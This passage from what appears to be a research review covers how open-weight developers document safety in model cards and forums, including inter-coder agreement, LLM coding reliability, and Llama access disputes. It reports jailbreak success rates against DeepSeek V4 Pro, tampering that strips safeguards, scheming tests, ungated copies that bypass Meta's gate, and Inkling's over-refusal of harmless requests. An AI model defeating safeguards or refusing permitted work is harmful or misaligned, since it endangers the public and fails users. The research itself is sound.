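| Reason | The stated reason, or "not stated" | Before the change: screening for misuse, and slow approval. For the change itself: not stated |
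| Evidence | Links and dated copies for each entry | Three comments, and copies of the access page before and after |
| Who decided | The person or body, if known | An employee replied, but who decided is unknown |
| Outcome | What happened afterward | New users got access at once; effect on misuse unknown |

The record keeps the coder from filling gaps with guesses. The lab seems to have given up some safety for openness, since automatic approval ends the screening it said it wanted. But it may have finished its testing in those two weeks and seen no further safety benefit in screening. It might also have kept the form to collect sales contacts. Neither explanation appears in the thread, so both belong in the researcher's discussion, not in the "reason" field.

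If the lab had never replied, the coder would enter "no recorded decision". The thread would still show that a user saw a conflict, but it should not count as a choice by the developer. The coder should also record which kind of safety people mean. For example, Siddiq and colleagues collected more than 600 discussions about models that run code when loaded, and those concern the security of the user's computer rather than misuse of the model.

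Whether a thread is open or closed is weak evidence of its outcome. Yang and colleagues treated closed issues as resolved, but 40% were closed by the people who had raised them. Some of these people had found an answer, and others may have given up. The recorded outcome should therefore be based on a comment or a change to the repository.

### Checking that two coders agree

If only one person codes the threads, readers can't tell whether someone else would have coded them the same way. To check this, two people usually code the same threads separately and compare results before discussing them. The percentage of threads they agree on can be misleading, because two coders who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

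Suppose two coders read 200 threads and decide whether each contains a value tradeoff:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| **First coder: no** | 8 | 174 | 182 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They agree on 12 + 174 = 186 threads, or 93%. The first coder says yes 9% of the time and the second 10%. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say yes on 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.9% of threads and both would say no on 0.91 × 0.90 = 81.9%. Chance agreement is therefore 82.8%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually filled:

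κ = (0.93 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.59

On the widely used Landis–Koch scale, that is "moderate" agreement, just short of "substantial", which starts at 0.60. Kappa is lower because tradeoffs are rare, which makes chance agreement high. Agreement could exceed chance by at most 17.2 percentage points, and the 14 disagreements removed 7 of those points. If half the threads had contained tradeoffs and the coders had still disagreed on 14, kappa would have been about 0.86.

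The low kappa also reflects real disagreement between the coders. At least one coder saw a tradeoff in 26 threads, but they disagreed about 14 of the 26. That is a problem for anyone studying those threads, however many irrelevant threads the coders agree to ignore. The estimate of kappa is also rough. With 200 threads, the 95% range runs from about 0.39 to 0.80. It is best to publish all four counts and have both coders read more of the threads that seem relevant.

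Published kappas should be read with the same care. Liu, Yu and colleagues report 0.87 across all their topics, which is high but is little evidence of agreement on the four threads about bias and moderation. Yang and colleagues report 0.72, but for checking that a repository really belonged to a paper. Two of the researchers sorted the issues together, so there was no independent agreement on the sorting to measure. Lee and colleagues had one person do all the coding and discussed it in team meetings. That is reasonable for exploring what people mean by openness, but less so for counting how many people hold each view.

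Even when the coding is reliable, one busy model can dominate a count of threads. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' sample, one image-editing model accounted for 31 of the 53 threads about output quality. A study of developers should therefore also report episodes per release or per company.

### Comparing versions of a card or license

A researcher can download each saved version of a model card and have a program mark the lines that changed. Most changes will be updated links, corrected typos and new test scores. The researcher can sort the rest by effect, such as adding a warning, removing one, or widening or narrowing what users may do.

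Software can do some of this sorting, but existing categories don't fit value tradeoffs well. Castaño and colleagues used a small language model to classify commit messages as fixing a fault, improving something that works or adapting to a new environment. A developer who removes a ban on military use might describe the edit in any of those terms, or write only "Update README".

The next step is to look for a reason in the commit message, the pull request and the threads from the preceding weeks. If a developer adds a warning two days after a complaint, the complaint may have prompted it, but the developer could already have planned the change. A commit message that links to the complaint is much stronger evidence than the timing.

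A researcher studying licenses has to compare the license named in the model card's metadata, the license file and any terms on another website, because each can change separately. If a card only links to a use policy on the company's site, edits to the policy won't show up in the repository's history, so the researcher needs dated copies of that page. A copied repository can also lack the original's history, as the independent copy of Inkling does.

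Castaño and colleagues suggest studying change across many developers with cohort studies, a method borrowed from medicine. A researcher could choose models released in the same few months, some with gates and some without, and save their cards, settings and download counts every month. This would show which cards changed first and whether gated models changed differently. It wouldn't prove that the gates caused any difference, because companies that use gates may also have more staff to maintain their cards. A new feature on Hugging Face could also change many cards at once.

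A field can be filled in without giving readers useful information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* scores whether information is present and warns that the content can be vague or outdated. If a model card gains a "Risks" heading followed by "Use responsibly", a program may record an improvement in documentation, while a human coder would see that readers learn nothing new from it.

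### How far language models can do the coding

Language models can read every thread in a collection, which would remove the need for sampling and most keyword filters. It is hard to establish whether they code the threads well enough, because the usual test is how closely they match human coders, who disagree with one another.

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five language models code 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. There were 72 possible codes, and messages received two on average. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of codes both sides chose by the number either side chose. They left out codes that neither side chose because counting those would have made everyone look accurate. The overlap was 0.52 among the humans and 0.30 between the models and the humans.

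An education expert then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who had produced them. The expert preferred the human set 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference easily explained by chance. So a model that disagrees with human coders may have a different but equally good reading. But this was one expert judging one kind of text, and teachers' requests are probably easier to interpret than a company's reasons for continuing to restrict access to a model.

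Language models still code rare categories poorly, at least when the models are small. Alshaikh, Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety*, gave three models 116 quotes from online communities for software professionals. Kappa between the models and the human coding averaged 0.33 to 0.44. People had labeled four quotes as "sharing negative feedback", but Gemini 2.5 Flash, when given no examples, applied that label 5.25 times as often, or to about 21 quotes. A similar error in a study of tradeoffs would make a rare event look common. Results also varied between runs with the same instructions, so a single run is not enough.

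Small errors in labels can reverse a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to redo 37 labeling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. The best models they tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small ones for about half. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% for identifying ideology or the way a text frames an issue. Coding value conflicts looks more like identifying ideology or framing than detecting humor. Current models are much stronger, so the error rates have probably fallen, but the study found that even very accurate models could produce wrong conclusions when an effect was close to the threshold of statistical significance.

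They also found that researchers could produce almost any result they wanted by trying a few models and rewording the instructions. Choosing the model and instructions before seeing the results guards against this, as does human labeling. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. Such corrections, however, make a study more likely to miss real effects.

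Coding with several models can still produce errors. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024) found that when models agreed with one another, they also tended to agree with people. But models and people can make the same mistake, as the blind expert's verdicts on some codes showed. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had AI coders debate their disagreements and found higher accuracy after intense debates that remained unresolved, so a quick consensus between models doesn't guarantee quality.

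It makes sense to let a model make the first pass and have people check both what it flagged and what it passed over. *Detecting UX smells in Visual Studio Code using LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5 this way to sort reports of design problems in a code editor. Three researchers reviewed 10% of the issues it had classified and 10% of those it had not. The model was right about 69.5% of the time, and the researchers revised its instructions. For the episode record, the model could also be required to quote the passage that supports each entry, so that a person can quickly reject an invented reason.

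Many researchers don't discuss these risks. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (Gomes, Palomba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 tasks that software engineering researchers had done with language models. For 39 of them (56.5%), the published paper mentioned no threat to validity from using the model. Readers of those papers have little way of knowing whether anyone checked for such errors.

### Quoting public posts

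Anyone can read a public thread, but the people who post there usually expect to reach a developer and a few other users. Some reveal a name, an employer or a reason for wanting access. Liu, Yu and colleagues identify the users they quote only by a thread number, but a search for the exact quotation may still reveal the account. One user they quote suspected that Meta had turned down a request because of the user's name.

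Paraphrasing a post is safer than quoting it, provided the researcher checks that a search for the new wording doesn't lead back to the original. It also makes the evidence harder for readers to verify, so researchers can keep the original text in an archive that other researchers can apply to use. A company that explains its license in public should expect people to quote it by name. An employee's informal answers fall between personal posts and official statements, and a researcher can often attribute them to the company without naming the employee.

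Deleted posts are harder to handle. Lee and colleagues removed them to respect users' privacy, even though Reddit archives may still hold copies. A researcher can record that a comment disappeared, and when, without reproducing it. Some live posts also need careful handling, such as those that link to leaked weights or explain how to remove a model's safeguards. The researcher can describe the post's purpose and leave out the link and the instructions.

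## What do model cards say about safety?

Almost every popular open-weight model now has a model card, so cards are the easiest place to check what developers disclose about safety. The format predates today's open-weight language models and was designed out of concern about a different kind of harm.

### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model. The team, mostly Google employees, was responding to AI systems that worked worse for some people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made a disproportionate number of errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. People discovered faults like these only after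 companies had deployed the systems.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed that model cards break results down by group and by combinations of groups. A face detector's average score can look good while one group gets poor results, and a model might do well for women overall and for Black people overall but badly for Black women. They compared the problem to car safety, where crash testers added dummies with typical female proportions only after research had shown that side impacts caused serious head injuries more often in women than in men.

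The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under intended use, developers also list unsuitable uses, an idea borrowed from warning labels on food and toys. Mitchell and colleagues expected readers to include software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

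"Model Cards for Model Reporting" does not focus mainly on deliberate misuse. Its two sample cards describe a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. None of the nine headings specifically covers what a malicious user could do with the model or how easily someone could remove its safeguards. There is also no heading for what the developer gave up to make the model safer, so a developer could fill in every section without mentioning a tradeoff.

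A developer can also follow the model card format closely without disclosing how it trained its model. Mitchell and colleagues concede that information about training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they do not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

### What the first surveys found

Hugging Face made model cards its standard form of documentation, but most uploaders left them blank at first. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) collected the cards of all 55,280 models on the site on July 4, 2022. Only 21,902, about 40%, had a card with anything in it. Ethical considerations were among the topics developers covered least.

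Seven months later, *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024) covered 159,132 models. The site's tags listed training data for about 14% of them, and 32% had a stated license. The researchers also read 389 cards by hand, choosing the most-downloaded models in each field, and found that only 72 (about 18%) described a possible bias.

The first of those figures undercounts disclosure because it relies on tags, and 83 of the 226 hand-read cards that mentioned training data did so only in the text. The last figure, 18%, is low partly because the researchers' sample included 62 reinforcement-learning models, which learn by trial and error, often in simulated environments. None of those models' cards mentioned bias, and some of the models had only about 550 downloads. Without those 62 models, the share rises to 22%.

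A few of the cards contained useful evidence. One described a model that rates sentences as positive or negative. The model gave "This film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive, but only 0.08 when Afghanistan replaced France. Anyone considering the model for news stories or customer reviews can see from this example what might go wrong, and can repeat the test in a minute.

Such examples were rare even among the cards that did discuss ethics. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, started with 2,347 model cards and README files (a repository's introductory page) from GitHub and Hugging Face. They searched for ethical keywords, threw out irrelevant matches, grouped near-identical passages and read one document from each group. This left 265 documents, from which they derived 81 codes in six themes:

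| Theme | Share of the 265 documents |
|---|---|
| Risks in the model's behavior | 49% |
| Restrictions on use | 49% |
| Ways to reduce risk | 43% |
| Other, such as disclaimers and future research | 39% |
| References to other material | 32% |
| Problems with the training data | 28% |

These are shares of distinct texts that discuss ethics, so they don't mean that half of all models come with a warning about behavior. A warning copied into fifty cards counts once. Copying was common, and even after grouping, 21 documents contained the same stock sentence about research into bias in language models.

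Most of the warnings were general. In the documents, 38% of the mentions of biased output didn't say whom it might harm. Advice to other developers was vaguer still. Of 108 suggestions, about 30% were to assess the risks of the developer's own application, 15% were to fine-tune the model further, and 33% were generalities such as taking "appropriate" measures. The remaining 22% were specific suggestions to filter the model's inputs or outputs.

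Gao and colleagues counted only 61 passages about the developers' own work on reducing risk, and some of those acknowledged that little had been done. The documents contained far more about what other people should do. Developers of general-purpose models have some excuse, because they can't foresee or test every application, but they know the training data and can test the original model before anyone else.

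Gao and colleagues divided the six themes into 18 sub-themes, including biased output, malicious use and environmental impact, but none is about how much a safeguard reduced a model's capability or openness. Some developers did limit how people should use a model. Meta, for instance, stated that its translation model NLLB-200 was for research and "not released for production deployment". That statement doesn't show whether Meta had made the model any less capable for the sake of safety.

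The cards of less prominent models contain even less information. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) studied the 500 most-downloaded models for classifying text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked every card for 39 pieces of information listed in Hugging Face's template. They found nothing about bias, risks and limitations in 96% of the cards. The film example shows that this kind of model can have a serious bias, so the developers had something to report. Kadasi and colleagues also concluded that about 88% of the developers overstated their models' performance, which is a reason to be careful with the capability scores in cards as well.

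### The 500 most-downloaded models in 2026

The most detailed recent count is by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They took the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026, and recorded what each one's documentation contained:

| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
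| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit license | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The 40% figure from 2022 covered every model on the site, while the first row covers only the most popular, so the difference between them doesn't show a rise.

The share of models with a use policy depends heavily on how one company's models are counted. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the model cards nor the licenses refer to it, so Chae and colleagues left it out. The sample included 96 Qwen models (19.2%), and counting them would raise the number of models with a use policy from 106 (21.2%) to 202 (40.4%). Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a person downloading the model would see. Chae and colleagues doubt that many of these policies bind anyone, since the standard open source licenses used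 with some of them allow any use.

Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords in 12 risk categories, based on a guide to generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Information security keywords appeared for 288 models, keywords about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons for 256, and keywords about harmful bias for 183.

The number of keywords in a card depended mostly on who wrote it. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many, and cards for Qwen models few. Chae and colleagues also used a program to convert each card into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and then grouped the cards by those numbers. Several large developers' cards formed their own groups, while those of many smaller developers were scattered. This is good evidence that companies have house styles, but weaker evidence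 that they differ in how they treat safety. A company's cards also share product names, formatting and installation instructions, which would group them together even if every company's safety section were the same.

Companies write their cards from templates, so the 500 models reflect far fewer than 500 separate decisions about what to disclose. If Alibaba added one paragraph on safety to its template, nearly a fifth of the sample could change.

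Popular models didn't have more safety documentation than less popular ones. Chae and colleagues compared downloads with the number of keywords in several ways, and downloads always accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The widely used DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models included both sparsely and more fully documented ones.

Other studies do find a link between documentation and popularity. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models from a set of 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which covers about 32,000 cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. Kadasi and colleagues found that better-documented sentiment models were more popular.

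These results are compatible with those of Chae and colleagues for two reasons. The 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied were all already popular, so a difference would be harder to detect. Chae and colleagues also counted words about risk, whereas Wu and colleagues measured length and practical features such as code examples. Users may well choose a model because its card explains how to run it, and not care whether the card covers misuse. If so, developers have a commercial reason to write good instructions but not to report safety tests. None of the studies tested that explanation directly, and many downloads come from automated programs that never read a card.

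### Why a keyword count does not measure safety work

The results for security and CBRN weapons look surprisingly high, with more than half the models counted in each category. The keyword lists may explain why. The security list includes "capabilities", and the CBRN list includes every word that begins with "capabilit", so a developer that praises its model's coding capabilities scores in both categories. For example, DeepSeek writes in its card for V4 Pro, which came out after the count, that the model "significantly advances the knowledge capabilities of open-source models". This claim about performance would count as a mention of both security and weapons.

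Other words on the lists are just as ambiguous. "Synthetic" is in the category for obscene and abusive content, presumably because of synthetic sexual images, but developers use it constantly to describe training data. Words that begin with "environment" count as environmental impact, and programmers use "environment" for the software setup in which a model runs. Meanwhile, the lists don't include "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), "refuse" or "red team" (people who attack a system to test it). Some made-up sentences show the effect:

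| Sentence in a card | Categories it would count toward | What a reader learns about safety |
|---|---|---|
| "The model has strong coding capabilities." | Security, CBRN weapons | Nothing |
| "We used synthetic data." | Obscene and abusive content | Almost nothing |
| "Outputs may show bias." | Harmful bias | A risk exists, of unknown size |
| "The model refused 97% of jailbreak attempts." | None | A test result |

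Only a recount without the ambiguous words could show how much those words inflated the totals. Gao and colleagues' results suggest the effect can be large. They checked a sample of 243 Hugging Face cards that matched their own, narrower list of ethical keywords, and 88 (36%) had nothing to do with ethics. Most of these false matches came from two words, "disclaimer" and "private", which they then dropped from the list.

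The 75.2% figure for safety-specific fields may have the same weakness. Chae and colleagues say their analysis covered keywords, use policies and licenses, so the figure probably comes from the keyword search. They also complain that many safety sections consist of statements such as "may generate harmful content" and don't say what the developer tested, how the model failed or under what conditions its safeguards stopped working.

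Even a perfect list of keywords would measure how much a developer wrote about safety, not how much work it did. A company can paste a long warning into a hundred cards in an afternoon, while another might spend months on testing and report the outcome in one line. People could produce a more useful count by recording whether each card names a risk, describes a test, gives the result and explains the method well enough for others to repeat it. The sentiment model's card, with its two film sentences and two probabilities, would do well on that measure despite containing few keywords.

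### Five models side by side

Reading the documents for individual models gives a better idea of what developers disclose. Inkling and DeepSeek V4 are recent models from an American and a Chinese company, respectively. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3, both from 2025, are two of the most downloaded open-weight families. Dolly 2.0, from 2023, is older but far more open. The American company Databricks built it on Pythia, a fully open model, and published the fine-tuning data.

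Of these, Inkling has the widest range of documented safety tests. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists them on its own page. They cover weapons, hacking, flattery, manipulation, psychological harm, deception and sabotage, among other things. The list gives no results and refers readers to the original card for more.

The original card does contain scores, including the 78.0% for handling dangerous requests safely and 95.9% for answering harmless ones. The second score is the closest thing to an admitted drawback, since it means Inkling failed to answer about one harmless request in 25. But the card doesn't show how many of those failures came from safety training.

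The card is much less informative about training data. Thinking Machines Lab says it may have filtered the data to remove low-quality material "or to advance safety or other objectives". Readers can't tell from this what the company removed, how much of it was dangerous or whether the model lost useful knowledge for the sake of safety. Simon Willison wrote in his post *Inkling* that the card was much shorter than those American labs usually publish, and that the separate document about training data contained almost nothing of interest.

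DeepSeek has published two model cards for V4, one on Hugging Face and one on its own website. In the Hugging Face card, it calls the V4 Pro model at its highest reasoning setting "the best open-source model available today". In the website card, it describes the model as suited to everyday questions and general agent tasks. Under the heading for acceptable use, DeepSeek cites its terms of service for customers who use the model on its servers. For people who download the weights, it cites only the MIT license, which permits any use and so sets no safety limits.

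Two other organizations have published figures on how V4 Pro handles dangerous requests. Inkling's card reports that V4 Pro handled them safely 36.0% of the time, less than half of Inkling's own rate. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past V4 Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area tested, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Inkling's developer, Thinking Machines Lab, competes with DeepSeek and chose which benchmarks to publish. FAR.AI, the research organization behind *Security Stress Test*, also tested Inkling for Thinking Machines Lab. Its V4 Pro results were published in May, so they don't cover the version that replaced the preview model on August 13, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). Still, two separate tests suggest that V4 Pro's safeguards are weak, and DeepSeek's claims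 about performance don't disclose this.

OpenAI and Alibaba differ most in how they covered tampering, meaning fine-tuning or other changes that remove a model's safeguards or add harmful abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documents for OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3. OpenAI devoted a separate paper to what happens when someone fine-tunes gpt-oss for harmful purposes, and included the unflattering result that a form of data filtering didn't work on the model. In Alibaba's documents, Casper and colleagues found one to three sentences on filtering data for safety and no mention of tampering tests.

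Databricks employees wrote the examples used to fine-tune Dolly 2.0, and the company warns in the model card that the data "likely reflects the interests and semantic choices of Databricks employees", who are not representative of the world's population. This is a modest safety statement, since it concerns bias rather than misuse and doesn't report a test. But anyone can open the dataset and check it, while Inkling's users can't check what Thinking Machines Lab filtered out, or why.

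Across the five models, developers admit weaknesses more readily than they attribute them to their own choices. Databricks explains where a bias comes from, OpenAI reports that a safeguard failed, and Inkling's scores show some unnecessary refusals. In these cases, no developer says that it accepted a specific loss of capability in return for a specific gain in safety, which a researcher would need to record a tradeoff.

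### Is the evidence in another document?

Developers can reasonably reply to criticism of thin cards that a card is only a summary. The original proposal called for one or two pages, and a full account of safety testing can be much longer. Many companies put the full account in a technical report, a separate safety document (often called a system card) or a blog post. Researchers who read only model cards could therefore mistake a short card for a lack of testing.

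The reply is weak for small models. Kadasi and colleagues gave a card partial credit if it sent readers to a paper for the missing information, but still found nothing on bias, risks and limitations in 96% of cards. In Gao and colleagues' collection, 32% of the documents referred to outside material, but only 13% referred to something the developers themselves had written. The rest cited material such as general research on bias or a large company's guidelines, which contain no test results for the model.

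Large developers have more staff and usually publish reports, so Casper and colleagues provide a fairer test. They took the ten organizations with the most downloads that had released language models in 2025 and chose the most popular model from each. They then searched both the technical reports and the model cards for five kinds of safeguard: filtering training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing it after tampering, releasing it in stages and making copies traceable. These are the results for the first and third:

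| Model family | Developer | Filtering data for safety | Testing after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | Not mentioned |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | Not mentioned |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | Not mentioned |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | Not mentioned |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | Not mentioned |
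| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EXAONE Deep | LG | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of the ten mentioned the other three safeguards. Casper and colleagues also examined image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Only FLUX and Wan came with any mention of filtering data for safety, and none of the models came with any mention of the other four safeguards.

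So the reply holds for gpt-oss, whose most important safety evidence is in a separate paper, but not for the other nine, at least on tampering. It is also weak for Qwen. Chae and colleagues found few safety keywords in Qwen cards. Casper and colleagues also checked Qwen3's technical report, where Alibaba might have put its safety evidence instead, and found only a few sentences about these safeguards.

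The table by Casper and colleagues covers only measures that matter especially for open weights. It leaves out ordinary refusal training, standard tests of harmful output and filters that run alongside a model, because developers use those for closed models too or because anyone who downloads the weights can easily switch them off. A model with two entries of "not mentioned" may have had plenty of safety work of those other kinds. The researchers also recorded how much each developer wrote rather than how good the work was, and they warn that the results are not a scorecard. IBM's section on filtering doesn't necessarily describe a better filter than Microsoft's paragraph.

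The reply is partly right for Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the testing in more detail. Four outside organizations had early access to the model. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also ran its own tests, including harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, and fine-tuned the model to try to bring out the worst it could do. It says the results of its own tests were in line with those of other open-weight models.

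The company published the post on July 31, 16 days after releasing the weights. Anyone who downloaded Inkling in the first two weeks had to decide how to use it before the post was available, although the model card already contained some of the results.

Casper and colleagues suggest several reasons why no document might mention a particular safeguard. Developers may not be using it, may be using it without writing about it, or may be waiting for methods that work. In some studies, data filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons, but it didn't work on gpt-oss. Cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power that took, which makes it hard to tell why the method succeeded in one model and failed in another. One filter that worked also removed many harmless documents, and a card could easily report such losses.

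## What do people argue about in issue trackers and forums?

Model cards contain what developers choose to publish, but in discussion threads users can ask for more, and everyone can see whether the developer answers. To learn about a developer's values from a thread, it helps to separate complaint, explanation and negotiation. A user who writes "Why did you reject me?" is complaining. A developer who replies that it rejects applications without a full name is explaining. If the user then offers an employer's name instead and the developer accepts it, they have negotiated. The threads described below contain many complaints, few explanations from the people who made the decisions, and hardly any negotiation.

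### How long people discuss a model

Most models on Hugging Face attract no discussion. Choksi and colleagues collected data on the 1,122,334 models, from 247,838 authors, on the site between May 25, 2022, and December 10, 2024. Only 94,997 of these models (8.5%) had a comment or a pull request. Those models had 317,669 comments and pull requests in total, or about 3.3 each.

On average, a model had two discussion participants and 43 days of activity. Bots, stray late comments and a few models with long histories raise the average duration, so a typical discussion ends sooner.

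Discussion of busy models fades too. Among models with at least 100 days of activity, comments peaked around the release, fell steeply over the first 50 days and then stayed low. The decline tended to be steeper for models with more contributors, whereas popular software projects usually last longer than unpopular ones. Developers rarely update weights after release, so volunteers have little to work on except the documentation. Many users move to the next model. Choksi and colleagues saw this among models tagged for MLX, Apple's software for running AI on Apple chips, where comments surged around one release, died away and surged again around another.

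This gives users little bargaining power, and developers can often wait out requests they dislike. In a long-running software project, a critic can keep pressing, gain influence by doing useful work, or start a rival version and take other contributors along. But Choksi and colleagues argue that a rival version of a model gives critics little leverage, because most users will have moved on before it is ready.

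Slow replies also hurt users more when their interest in a model is brief. Meta warns in its documentation page *Hugging Face* that reviewing an application for Llama could take up to a few days. Someone who waits a week may have chosen another model by then, and a researcher could mistake that person's silence for satisfaction.

Complaints about one model may affect the next one. A company that ignores requests for looser license terms might loosen them for its next model, after people have stopped posting in the original thread. Researchers who want to know whether a complaint worked would therefore need to check the next model's card and license as well.

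### How much of the discussion concerns safety?

Hugging Face threads about popular models rarely concern bias or moderation. Liu, Yu and colleagues assigned 781 topic labels to the 662 threads in their sample, since a thread could have several topics. Only four labels (0.5%) concerned bias or moderation, while a third concerned documentation, running a model or fine-tuning it.

The researchers sorted threads by topic rather than by value, but some of their topics have a fairly clear connection to openness, capability or safety:

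| Topic | Labels | Value most directly involved |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to download a model | 85 | Use openness |
| Quality of the output | 53 | Capability |
| Training data | 7 | Process openness |
| License terms | 5 | Use openness |
| Bias and fairness | 2 | Safety |
| Content moderation | 2 | Safety and capability |

The content moderation label mainly covers complaints that restrictions are too strict. None of the topics covers worries about what other people might do with a model.

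This is partly because people visit a model's page to use the model. A person whose face appears in a deepfake probably doesn't know which model produced it and has little reason to post there. Liu, Yu and colleagues also left out models whose threads were mostly political, which removed some arguments about censorship. The result is good evidence that users of popular models seldom raise safety in public, but not of how much safety matters to developers or the public.

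Users pay more attention to claims about capability. Seven threads were about attempts to reproduce published test scores. One user, for example, reached only 66.64% on a test where the expected score was 68.4%. Differences in setup could explain a gap of that size. A developer would give up only time by replying with the exact settings, and doing so could improve both process openness and the evidence for the model's capability.

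### Who explains Llama's access gate?

The largest group of arguments about openness concerns permission to download Meta's Llama models. Meta requires applicants for Llama 3 8B to share their contact information and accept its license.

Choksi and colleagues read all the discussion threads for this model. A pinned thread about how to get access drew 35 responses, including several from people who could not get past the license form. Some had refused to share their contact details with Meta and wondered whether that was why it had turned them down. Another thread, named after the standard rejection message, drew 53 responses, in which users compared their experiences. The researchers concluded that the restrictions had become a main subject of discussion, at the expense of technical questions.

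Individual threads show how little applicants learn about their requests. In *Please help : request to access the repo*, ghghghfff asked for help after almost a week without a decision. The replies included a suggestion to check the top of the model page, a report of the same problem, and a guess that approval should be almost immediate. Then osanseviero, an account with a Meta Llama badge, closed the thread. It doesn't show whether ghghghfff got access.

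After being refused access to Llama 3.2 3B, dawnbreaker887 asked Meta to "please give access" in a post titled *Why rejected me repo authors. :-(*. Over the following weeks, three more people replied that the same had happened to them. The complaint gives no reason why Meta should change its mind.

In *Access to models*, by contrast, aidando73 offered Meta free work in return for access. The user wanted to contribute to Llama's public code, linked to a proposed change and mentioned a broken link that also needed fixing. This could have started a negotiation, but the thread shows no reply.

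When developers don't explain their decisions about access, other users try to. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user asked why they could get the model through Meta's website but not through Hugging Face. Someone replied that Meta's employees decide who gets access and that Hugging Face doesn't normally intervene. In *Request to download / access Llama 3.3 rejected*, a user asked what qualifies a person to download a "supposedly open-source model". Others suggested Mistral or Qwen instead, and one pointed out that only Meta knew its reasons.

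Some explanations from users are little more than guesses. On Hugging Face's forum, someone asked how to appeal after Meta refused them access to Llama 2. One reply said, without giving a source, that Meta rejects people who live in the European Union, and recommended ungated copies from Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software. In a snapshot of one Llama 3 repository on Hugging Face, an open thread is titled "regionally discriminatory", so at least one other person suspected that location mattered. But neither thread establishes what rule Meta applied. Researchers who code these threads should record who gave each explanation, so that they don't mistake a user's guess for company policy.

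In *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a self-taught student who needed the models for paid online courses asked the most useful questions: what the eligibility criteria were, whether rejected applicants could appeal and whether applicants needed an institutional affiliation. Meta could answer all of these without discussing anyone's application. It has a reason to keep some checks secret, since publishing the criteria could help dishonest people meet them, but that reason hardly applies to saying whether an appeals process exists.

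The threads show how this loss of openness hurt applicants, but they include no explanation from Meta, so it's hard to say what the company gained. It may have wanted to screen out dangerous users, comply with laws in certain countries or learn who its customers were.

Copies also limit what the gate can achieve. DJ-Research's *Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct* contains the unmodified weights along with Meta's license and use policy. People who download it get the same written terms without Meta reviewing an application. This copy had only 43 downloads in the month before one snapshot, so it probably had little effect. A gate, like the filter that the deepfake developers discussed, stops fewer people when a way around it is easy to find, and helpful forum users make such workarounds easier to find.

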